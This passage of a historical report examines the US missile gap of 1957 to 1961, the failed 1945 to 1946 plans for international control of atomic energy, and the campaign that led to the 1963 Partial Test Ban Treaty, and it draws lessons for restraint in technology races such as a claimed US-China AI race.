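In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* cites an aide to President Eisenhower who recalled that the president did not see Sputnik itself as a threat, but cared about the evidence it gave about Soviet long-range missiles. A government report in November warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. If the gap was real, Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate.

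*Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird, 2013), a CIA overview of the episode, counts about a dozen strategic attack programmes that received new or faster funding at the same time as part of the American response. The alarm made the American ICBM programme larger and more urgent but did not create it, since the missile had its first (failed) flight test in June 1957, before the Soviet announcement.

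The official estimates of Soviet strength were initially based on very little evidence. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history, traces the controversy to a December 1957 estimate, which suggested that the Soviet programme might be on a "crash" basis. Ellsberg remembered the summer of 1958 as the high point, when the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961 at the latest and thousands later in the decade. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these expectations by announcing in February 1959 that his country had organized mass production of ICBMs. A CIA paper that June treated the claim as fact.

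A panel of outside missile experts met in August 1959. It had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet test flights since the previous November but found that there had been only 15. The next major estimate, approved in February 1960, accordingly dropped the idea of a Soviet crash programme. Lacking a better basis for their numbers, analysts based the low end of the estimate's range on the output of one missile factory and the high end on the output of two.

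By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on a single projection. That month's estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, states that they could not positively identify any operational launch site. They reasoned instead from Soviet strategy and production practices. They also calculated how many missiles the Soviets would need to cripple the American bomber bases, but the answers varied too much to be useful. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) record the resulting projections for mid-1961. The CIA expected 150 missiles on launchers, the Air Force 200, and the Army and Navy 50.

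| Date of estimate | Mid-1961, main estimate | Mid-1961, Air Force | Mid-1963, main estimate | Mid-1963, Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 (CIA) | 200 | 400 (CIA) | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (in September) | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 |

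The Air Force based its high missile estimates on the belief, held by its intelligence chief, that the Soviet Union wanted decisive military superiority, not just deterrence. When a working group checked about 95 suspected launch sites in early 1960 and could confirm only the test range, the Air Force concluded that American intelligence was missing the evidence. Much of the Soviet Union had never been photographed, so nobody could prove the Air Force wrong. A spy plane might have found the one place where the missile was deployed, Plesetsk in the north, but the Soviets shot the plane down on 1 May 1960 before it got there.

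Competition for the defence budget also affected the estimates. Bird and Bird point out that the services knew projections of Soviet forces would influence their shares of the budget, and that the largest exaggerations came from the Air Force, which had the most to gain. The Army and Navy had the opposite incentive, since a lower estimate of Soviet missiles weakened the Air Force's claim on the money. Their estimates were the closest, but that does not show they were more objective.

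Saying that the danger had shrunk was also politically risky. In January 1960 Eisenhower's defence secretary told Congress that there was no missile gap. A week later senators led by Lyndon Johnson questioned the director of the CIA, Allen Dulles, about why the "yardstick" for measuring the threat had changed. John F. Kennedy then made the gap a major issue in his presidential campaign. The Department of Defense's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a declassified recollection, adds that newspapers were reporting that the Soviets had hundreds of operational launchers and the United States had none. Belfield considers it unclear how much Kennedy believed in the gap and how much he simply found it useful. According to TIME's *The Missile Gap Flap*, the issue gave his administration its first embarrassment when his own defence secretary, Robert McNamara, briefed reporters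 on the relative strength of the two sides.

### The correction and what followed

Satellite photographs settled the question of whether the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. The first successful American reconnaissance satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 spy-plane flights combined. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force was practically nonexistent. His report alone did not persuade the intelligence agencies, which still estimated in June that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers. Photographs taken that summer then showed that many of the suspected sites were empty.

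The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the estimate of 21 September, made a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The declassified text does not support the claim in Ellsberg's memoir that the estimate found exactly four Soviet missiles, against about forty American ones. American analysts reached the figure of four later, after studying the whole Soviet programme, and it makes the earlier overestimate even larger than it looked at the time.

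According to the same estimate, however, the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. The estimate attributed the shortage of ICBMs to a decision in about 1958 to build only a few of the cumbersome first model and wait for a better one. Ellsberg concluded from the shortage that Khrushchev had deliberately given up his only chance of a disarming first strike, and that this "virtually demolished" the premise that the Soviets were bent on conquest. The intelligence agencies still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable. Their forecast for mid-1963 proved about right, so the Soviets had delayed their ICBM buildup but had not abandoned it.

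Belfield argues that secrecy sustained the myth of the missile gap, because the government classified the new figures above top secret. But secrecy cannot explain much of what happened after September 1961. Parkinson and Potter note that four days after that month's estimate, the *Washington Post* published its main finding in a column by Joseph Alsop, who had done much to promote the missile gap. In October the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, let the Soviets know in a speech that the United States knew they had been bluffing.

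The build-up continued anyway, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs in service. The Soviet Union then built the large force that Americans had feared a decade earlier, and by October 1972 American intelligence put it at 1,527 launchers. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, estimates in the 1960s did not account for how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American deployments. The Soviets were trying to catch up with a force that the United States had begun to expand partly by mistake. That mistake does not fully explain the race that followed, since the Soviets were already developing a better missile before the Americans pulled ahead.

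The correction failed to slow the United States partly because the dozen or so programmes that expanded after Sputnik had budgets, contractors and military commands behind them. Still, Bird and Bird credit the September estimate with giving the government a basis for more orderly weapons buying in 1962 and 1963. Being ahead also had a new attraction. The American Prospect (1994) published the record of a White House meeting in July 1961 at which military and intelligence leaders presented plans for a surprise attack. Some senior Air Force and CIA officials apparently believed that by late 1963 the US lead in missiles would be large enough for a successful first strike.

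After 1944 and after 1961, the United States seems to have acted like a state with a low C in the worked example, which races even if it trusts its rival to pause. Its leaders learned that Germany had stopped and that the Soviets were far behind, but this gave them no new reason to fear the weapons. The public message in 1961 was that the United States was winning, which left the race narrative intact. Governments also look further ahead than the players in the example. An official who expected the Soviets to have hundreds of missiles by the mid-1960s could accept that there was no missile gap and still want to keep building.

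### Whether preparing for the worst was reasonable

Critics suspect this kind of history of hindsight. In 1939 nobody outside Germany could know what Hitler would decide three years later, and a wrong guess might have given the Nazis a monopoly on the bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) describes both build-ups as regrettable, but still says the scientists were "surely right" to press for the bomb in 1942 with the intelligence they had. Belfield agrees that the decisions of 1939 to 1942 and of 1957 to 1959 were defensible. In the worked example, a 38% chance that the rival would pause justified restraint at C = 6, but few people in 1939 would have given Hitler even that chance of pausing.

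This defence weakens as information improves. It is stronger for the start of the Manhattan Project than for the months after late 1944, when it was evident that Germany had given up its bomb. Japan, the only enemy left after Germany surrendered in May 1945, had no serious bomb programme. The defence of the missile gap is strongest just after Sputnik and weaker by early 1960, when the expected test flights had not taken place and a search of the suspected sites had found nothing. By then the government could reasonably spend heavily on finding out whether the gap existed, as it did, but assuming the worst in the meantime was harder to justify.

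Two false alarms do not establish that governments usually exaggerate. Belfield gives a third example, the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers while the Soviets had only 30 of their new long-range model in 1956. But he also mentions times when governments underestimated their rivals, such as the American belief that the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb. He chose his cases as a warning and does not claim that they are typical.

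Better intelligence helps most before a government commits itself, and it is not always available. Missile sites are large enough to photograph from orbit, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warns that software is harder to verify and progress in AI is easier to fake. This makes it harder to check the claimed race between the United States and China. Even good information might not have kept Rotblat out of Los Alamos. Forty years after he left, he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

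## The failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control, 1945 to 1946

Unlike Germany, the Soviet Union went on to build an atomic bomb. In 1945 and 1946 American scientists and officials tried to prevent an arms race with it by putting atomic energy under an international authority. Famous people supported the effort, Hiroshima had shaken the public, and the American government officially backed it for a while, but neither country slowed its bomb programme.

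### Warnings before Hiroshima

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August. He urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on controlling it, warning that an arms race would otherwise follow the war. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) quotes Churchill's response that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

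On 11 June 1945, eight weeks before Hiroshima, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory completed a secret report for a committee that the Secretary of War had set up. James Franck chaired the group, which included Leo Szilard. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that other countries would overcome the American head start in three or four years and draw level in eight to ten. It argued that neither secrecy nor buying up uranium would prevent this, because scientists everywhere knew the basic physics and a country as large as the Soviet Union probably had its own uranium. A bigger stockpile would not make America safe either, since an enemy who feared being outgunned might strike first. Without an international agreement, the only effective protection the scientists knew of was to disperse America's major cities and essential industries.

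Franck and colleagues believed that every government would dread atomic war and that "only lack of mutual trust" could prevent an agreement. They therefore cared a great deal about how the world first learned of the bomb. If the United States dropped it on Japan without warning, they thought, other countries would find it hard to believe that Americans sincerely wanted to abolish it. So they recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations.

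They also advised that if an agreement was unlikely, the United States should delay even a demonstration of the bomb, so that rivals would join the race later and the American lead would grow.

The committee's Science Panel, four senior physicists including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. They also leaned towards the view that using the bomb would improve international prospects, the opposite of what the Chicago group feared.

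### The scientists' campaign

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public. Between October and December 1945 about thirty of them went to Washington to lobby, and they gave interviews, radio talks and speeches. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* began as part of this effort to warn people about the bomb. Einstein, Bohr and Oppenheimer contributed to a 1946 essay collection whose title, *One World or None*, summed up the scientists' message. Many Americans already believed that the next major war would destroy cities and kill millions.

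That fear did not lead the public to support a powerful international authority. Zaidi and Dafoe cite surveys from September 1945 in which about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the country could not keep it for long. In October, 67% wanted the major powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17% supported control through the United Nations Security Council.

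Even so, public pressure led President Truman to commit the United States to the principle of international control in late 1945, before his Secretary of State, James Byrnes, had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. Byrnes had hoped that the bomb would strengthen his bargaining position with the Soviets and changed his approach when it did not. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it the next month.

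Some of this official support was tactical. Zaidi and Dafoe describe officials who thought mainly in terms of national power. They backed negotiations because the idea was popular, and they hoped to blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed. Byrnes also wanted to keep atomic diplomacy inside the State Department. These officials helped turn the scientists' idea into government policy, but they had little reason to defend it once it required sacrifices.

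### The American plan

In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power agency. Oppenheimer led its technical advisers and drafted much of the result, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The committee thought a mere commitment to outlaw the bomb offered "little hope" of security, and its advisers thought inspection would not be enough either. They proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments altogether.

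An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own every uranium mine, refinery and plant that produced bomb material. It would run reactors and do research, including on weapons, so that its staff kept up with the field. Countries could still have power stations and laboratories, under licence and inspection, with fuel from the Authority. The Authority's monopoly would simplify verification, because a government caught running its own uranium mine would be in breach whatever its stated purpose.

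The plan also called for the Authority to spread its plants among several countries, so that if the system broke down and governments seized the plants in their territory, no country would have a decisive advantage.

The weakest technical assumption was that nuclear fuel could be "denatured". Oppenheimer's group hoped to make the fuel useless for bombs but still good for power by mixing in another isotope, a variant of the same element. The group admitted in its report that a skilled country might reverse the process, and other scientists soon attacked the idea as impractical. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that history has not confirmed it. Without denaturing, a country could have used fuel meant for civilian power stations to make bombs.

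The order of events made the plan politically difficult. The United States would hand over information, plants and finally bombs in stages, and the plan did not specify when it would stop making new bombs. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its own facilities before the Americans had disarmed.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report and wrote his own version. On 14 June 1946 he told the new commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). The speech was a clear example of a safety-first narrative. His plan was harder on the Soviet Union than the one Acheson and Lilienthal had proposed.

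| | Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Soviet proposal, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining | Run by the Authority | Left to private industry | No international ownership |
| Punishment for cheating | No automatic penalty | Swift and certain, with no veto | Set by each country's own laws |
| First major step | Gradual sharing of information | Survey of Soviet resources | Ban on atomic weapons |
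| American bombs | Given up at the end | Given up at the end | Destroyed within three months |

Under Baruch's plan, punishment for violators could include atomic attack. He also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this demand was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, a veto would not stop the others from responding as they saw fit, including by going to war. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was crucial, which left him little room to drop the demand.

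Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, made a more damaging criticism of the survey. He thought the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were that the Americans did not know how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. Baruch was asking it to reveal both at the start, after which the United States could decide whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto.

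The plan was popular with other governments. Within a week, the American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, reported that even the Soviet press had carried the news that six of them approved, including Britain and China. But the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, had already replied with a proposal to ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks. He would consider how to enforce the ban only after it was in place, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history. The United States would have had to give up its bombs before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Historians doubt that Moscow expected Washington to agree.

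The Soviet position shifted that autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October a Soviet physicist advising the delegation warned that his government looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. In November Stalin approved a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, within the framework of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. On 14 December a General Assembly committee unanimously adopted a resolution on arms reduction that included much of Molotov's wording.

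The agreement on wording did not settle who would inspect whom, or when. At the end of the month the atomic energy commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed the Security Council's approval, which the Soviet Union could block. Talks continued, but in November 1948 Soviet delegates still had instructions to treat production quotas as useless without a ban on the weapons.

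Meanwhile both countries kept working on atomic bombs. The United States had about seven at the end of 1946, 50 in 1948 and more than 100 in 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and close to the Chicago scientists' forecast. General Groves of the Manhattan Project had usually predicted that it would take twenty years. The United States responded by developing the much more powerful hydrogen bomb, which it tested in 1952.

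### Why the plan failed

Stalin's determination to have a bomb may be enough to explain the failure. He launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and historians find little sign that he feared the weapon or an arms race. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, but in the same remark he said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. The Wilson Center's cables show that Stalin followed the negotiations closely, but this does not mean he thought an agreement possible or desirable. The Soviet record is much thinner than the American one, so claims about what Stalin would have accepted are less secure than claims about Truman.

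American leaders were not ready to give up their lead either. Many expected to stay ahead for a decade or more, and Groves claimed in late 1945 that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of the world's uranium output. American forces had shrunk so much after the war that officials saw the bomb as essential to defending Western Europe. Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal to further concessions. One study that Hatz reviews concludes that Moscow rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

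These officials overrated the advantage they were protecting. Secrecy about the stockpile was so tight that in January 1946 military planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that called for 196 bombs, many times the number that existed. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him how few there were. Better information might have made the lead seem less valuable, but it might also have persuaded Truman to build bombs faster.

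In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a clear leader is willing to pause. The American plan would have required a much larger sacrifice than pausing, because the leader would eventually have had to share its knowledge and give up the weapon.

A more generous offer might have worked. The United States never offered to stop making bombs first, so nobody knows how Stalin would have responded. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have been enough. They describe the failure as overdetermined, meaning that any one of several causes could have produced it. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or much less conflict over Europe and Asia.

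Goodwill alone could not have solved the problem of inspection. Inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret bomb programme would also have learned where to attack the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders had some reason to worry about this, because several American generals favoured a preventive war during the American nuclear monopoly. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. Some advocates of force wanted to prevent a worse war later. Fear of the technology could therefore motivate an attack on a rival as well as restraint.

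In the United States, the national-security story returned before the plan was finished. In February 1946 newspapers reported a Soviet spy ring that had sought atomic secrets, and George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent Washington a long telegram arguing that Soviet policy was inherently expansionist. In March the Soviet Union missed a deadline for withdrawing its troops from Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. Public and official support for international control fell. By mid-1946, when Baruch presented his plan, Truman was losing interest in it, and in 1947 Oppenheimer himself asked the American delegate to withdraw from the talks. These events help explain why American support faded, but they cannot explain Stalin's bomb programme, which had started before any of them.

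The spy scare and Baruch's appointment caught the scientists unprepared. They spent much of 1946 fighting to keep the military from controlling atomic energy at home, which left less time for international plans. They also had little influence on the small circle around Truman. Rumours that a congressional committee would investigate researchers at Oak Ridge, one of the bomb project's sites, made some scientists more cautious about supporting international control.

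Nathan Sears's three conditions for macrosecuritization, the treatment of an issue as a threat to all humanity, all favoured the national security narrative in 1946: the United States had a monopoly on the bomb that the Soviet Union was determined to break, the scientists had less domestic influence than their opponents, and neither Truman nor Stalin feared the bomb more than the other side having an advantage. The safety-first narrative had become official American policy, but it was not dominant among the people who decided what to build.

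### Hiroshima as a warning

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were catastrophes for Japan. They also warned the United States and the Soviet Union, the competitors in the race that followed, by showing what the weapon could do without harming either country. No later case in this report begins with such clear evidence of the danger. The public could see photographs of ruined cities, and proposals that would have seemed absurd a year earlier reached the United Nations.

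But the bombings also gave other governments a reason to want the weapon. They showed that an atomic bomb worked and that a single aircraft could destroy a city with it, and Japan surrendered within days. Stalin ordered his crash programme that month. Britain, which had paused its project during the war, restarted it. Britain was an American ally, so its decision suggests that governments wanted the bomb for its value as well as out of fear of an enemy.

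An earlier campaign would have had no public support, because the bomb was secret until August 1945. Bohr and the Chicago scientists could appeal only to a few officials, most of whom were busy with the war, and they had no proof that the weapon would work. By the time they had public support and proof, Stalin was already committed to building his own bomb.

The demonstration that Franck and colleagues wanted might have avoided some of the mistrust caused by a surprise attack. But it would still have proved that the bomb worked, and they expected that without an agreement the race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". Soviet spies had been gathering information about the American project since at least 1943, so Stalin did not need a demonstration to learn of it.

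## The campaign against nuclear testing, 1954 to 1963

In 1946 scientists had urged the public to fear a future war. By 1954 the danger was already present, as radioactive fallout from weapons tests was reaching people's food. Campaigns against testing grew in many countries, and in August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. All three stopped testing there but moved their tests underground and kept building weapons.

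### Fallout

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) gives its yield as 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb; the planners had expected 6. The bomb stood on a coral reef, so the explosion threw up an enormous cloud of radioactive debris. American forces evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders but did not reach the people of Rongelap, about 110 miles away, for two days.

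Officials tried to keep the details secret, but the 23 crewmen of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, came home sick two weeks later. The boat had been 14 miles outside the official danger area. Later research put the crew's exposure at 290 roentgens, while the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons programme, limited its own staff to 3.9. One crewman, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September of a liver illness that the radiation may have made worse.

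India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea within weeks, because they thought the Soviets could use a pause to catch up and then break it.

Fallout also reached people who lived far from any test site. It fell on pasture, cows ate the grass, and children who drank the milk took radioactive strontium-90 into their bones and teeth. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes radioactive rain in Chicago in 1955 and strontium-90 in wheat and milk in 1959. The AEC denied that testing harmed anyone's health, although its own internal studies had raised questions about strontium-90 in food. Soviet and American tests contaminated the same milk, so the danger existed even without a war and no matter who won the race. This made it unusually well suited to a safety-first narrative.

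In St. Louis, a citizens' committee of scientists and physicians began collecting children's milk teeth to measure how much strontium-90 the teeth had absorbed. Volunteers handed out forms through schools, libraries and drugstores. According to the Becker Medical Library, they gathered almost 15,000 teeth in the first year and almost 300,000 by 1970, and dentists at Washington University analysed them. The research suggested that the average St. Louis child born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950.

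The UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* credits the baby-tooth findings with leading to the test ban treaty. The most famous figure, for children born in 1963, cannot have contributed, because those children did not lose their milk teeth until years later. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports that a physician, Eric Reiss, presented earlier results to the Senate in support of the treaty, but the governments had already agreed on its terms by then.

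The chemist Linus Pauling warned of leukaemia and genetic damage from fallout, and thousands of scientists signed his petition against testing. The best-known American group was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which the magazine editor Norman Cousins helped to found in 1957. Its founders wanted broader arms control as well as an end to fallout, and its first advertisement described a halt to testing as "a place to begin on the larger question of armaments control". A later advertisement showed Benjamin Spock, the country's most trusted paediatrician, frowning at a small girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried."

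### What Americans told pollsters

The polls seem contradictory because their questions differed. The table combines figures from Boyer, Graham's doctoral thesis *The Politics of Failure* (1989), and the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers' *American Public Supports Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*. *The Politics of Failure* reviewed 42 national and 18 state polls on testing.

| Date | Proposal | In favour | Source |
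|---|---|---|---|
| April 1954 | Go ahead with hydrogen bomb tests | 71% | Graham |
| 1955 to early 1956 | Continue testing | 80–84% | Graham |
| April 1957 | Stop if all other nations stop | 64% | Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers |
| April 1958 | The United States should stop | 28% | Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers |
| Late 1959 | Continue the joint moratorium | 77% | Boyer |
| September 1961 | Resume testing after the Soviets did (Minnesota only) | 89% | Graham |
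| August 1963 | The Senate should approve the treaty | 61% | Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers |

Graham finds that most Americans consistently opposed stopping nuclear tests alone but supported stopping if the Russians did too, which is how a player in an assurance game would answer. Support appeared to collapse between 1957 and 1958 because the 1957 poll question assumed that the Russians would also stop, and the 1958 question did not.

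Graham also doubts that fear of fallout mattered as much as most histories claim. The share of Americans who could say something accurate about fallout rose from 17% in 1955 to 56% in 1961, and by 1957 a slim majority thought it dangerous, but support for testing stayed fairly steady. He argues that activists were wrong to press for a moratorium, which had little public backing, because this hid the strong support for a negotiated ban. But his polls covered only Americans, and American officials also worried about opinion abroad.

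### The moratorium

President Eisenhower wanted to stop testing, partly to protect the country's reputation. In May 1954 he told his advisers that everybody seemed to think "we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) publishes records of the argument inside his government. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon argued that testing kept the United States ahead. In April 1958 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States", and warned that the country could lose Japan, Germany and Britain as allies.

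Two events that spring strengthened Dulles's side. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe expected the United States to be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year, and advised that a ban would therefore preserve its lead. Four days later, on 31 March, the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests. Eisenhower offered a one-year suspension in August. On 31 October, after a last round of tests on all sides, the three powers began negotiating a permanent ban, and none of them carried out a full-scale test for almost three years.

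The pause was a real change in the three competitors' behavior, and they made it without a treaty. They had carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. But they could still design and build weapons during the pause, and they were not obliged to continue it. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

In the spring of 1960 the negotiators came close to a deal that would have banned all but small underground tests and suspended even those for a time. Then the Soviets shot down an American spy plane heading for Plesetsk, and the talks stalled. Khrushchev, under pressure from his military and during a crisis over West Berlin, resumed testing on 1 September 1961. Kennedy resumed underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests the following April. Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, count 178 tests by the four nuclear powers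 in 1962, a record.

### Why underground tests were harder to check

A nuclear explosion in the open air produces sound waves, an electromagnetic pulse, and radioactive debris that other countries can collect far away. When a bomb explodes underground, most of the debris stays there, so distant observers have to rely mainly on the shaking of the ground, which can look much like a small earthquake.

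In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that a monitoring system of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. Inspectors would have to visit the site to settle doubtful cases.

The Americans first wanted about 20 inspections a year. They later asked for eight to ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviets never offered more than three. Khrushchev hated the idea of any foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, which made the gap harder for diplomats to close than it looks. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

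An American error made the problem worse. In January 1959 Eisenhower's science advisers announced that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. The Air Force office behind the new analysis had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Soviet delegates rightly disputed the figures, but the work was so secret that no one found the mistake for years. Meanwhile, the overestimate gave opponents of a ban, such as the physicist Edward Teller, another argument that the Soviets could cheat.

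A ban that still allowed underground tests needed no inspectors, since each side could detect violations from outside the other's territory. The United States proposed versions of this ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and the Soviet Union refused each time. Because this solution to the verification problem was available four years before the treaty, it does not by itself explain why the two sides agreed in 1963.

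### From Cuba to Moscow

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade. For nearly two weeks the two countries were close to the kind of war that the scientists of 1946 had warned about, until Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles.

On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year. *Looking Back*, by the historian Lawrence Wittner, describes how Cousins had met Khrushchev just before, carrying a message from Kennedy. Khrushchev believed that the Americans would settle for two to four inspections and had persuaded his colleagues to agree to two or three. When Kennedy asked for more, Khrushchev felt betrayed. Cousins returned in April, and after six hours Khrushchev accepted that the dispute was an honest misunderstanding and said that the next move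 was Kennedy's.

Cousins then urged Kennedy to make a speech proposing an end to the Cold War, and wrote a draft that Kennedy's speechwriter used. On 10 June 1963, at American University in Washington, Kennedy said that total war "makes no sense" in the nuclear age. He announced talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt. On 2 July he accepted a ban limited to the atmosphere, space and the oceans, and the negotiators finished the text on 25 July, after ten days of talks.

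The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19. To win over the Joint Chiefs, Kennedy had promised an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories.

### What changed after 1963

After signing the treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never tested in the atmosphere again. France and China refused to sign and together carried out 73 atmospheric tests from the mid-1960s to 1980, far fewer than the 231 that the other three had conducted in six years. Kimball and Boese credit the treaty with a significant reduction in fallout. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*, some underground tests still leaked radiation, with the worst leaks at a Soviet site in what is now Kazakhstan.

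The weapons programmes did not slow. Boyer reports that the United States conducted more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. The comparison exaggerates the increase because the earlier period includes the moratorium, but it rules out any large decline. Both sides continued the missile build-up that followed Sputnik, and engineers learned to fit several separately aimed warheads on one missile, so missile counts understate the growth. Bernard Feld, an arms-control specialist at MIT, said in 1975 that the treaty might have been an "ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster".

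### Why the treaty came in 1963

Wittner gives much of the credit to public pressure. Government records support him on the moratorium, since they show Eisenhower and Dulles repeatedly mentioning world opinion. The two men worried more about how testing made the country look than about whether fallout was dangerous. Citizens can therefore influence a government without changing its leaders' beliefs about the technology.

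His case is weaker for 1963. Americans had backed renewed testing less than two years earlier, and Cousins's meetings with Khrushchev were private diplomacy that Kennedy had encouraged. Still, Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger thought the State Department would never have proposed the American University speech on its own.

The Cuban missile crisis fits the timing better, and Kennedy and Khrushchev both showed more interest in a treaty after it. But the crisis did not make inspections acceptable, and Khrushchev kept rejecting a limited ban until late spring 1963. Something else must have changed his mind, or at least helped to change it.

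One possible reason for the test ban treaty is the wish to stop other countries from getting the bomb. In March 1963 Kennedy said that 15 to 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and called this "the greatest possible danger and hazard". He was especially worried about China, while the Soviets feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. Khrushchev's quarrel with China was getting worse that summer, and the American negotiator Averell Harriman believed Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate Beijing. This helps explain the Soviet change of position, but a treaty that allowed underground tests was a weak way to stop more countries from building nuclear weapons. Some of Kennedy's advisers doubted it would work, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

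Probably no single cause was enough to produce the 1963 treaty. Public concern put testing on the political agenda and made atmospheric tests embarrassing. The Cuban missile crisis and the rivalry with China gave the leaders reasons to settle, and the limits of detection determined what they could agree on. The treaty was also easier to accept because it let both sides continue developing weapons. Saving money cannot have been the motive, since underground tests were more expensive. The governments paid extra to stop the kind of testing the public most disliked, which is some evidence that the campaign had an effect.

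### Injuries, a near miss and the end of the campaign

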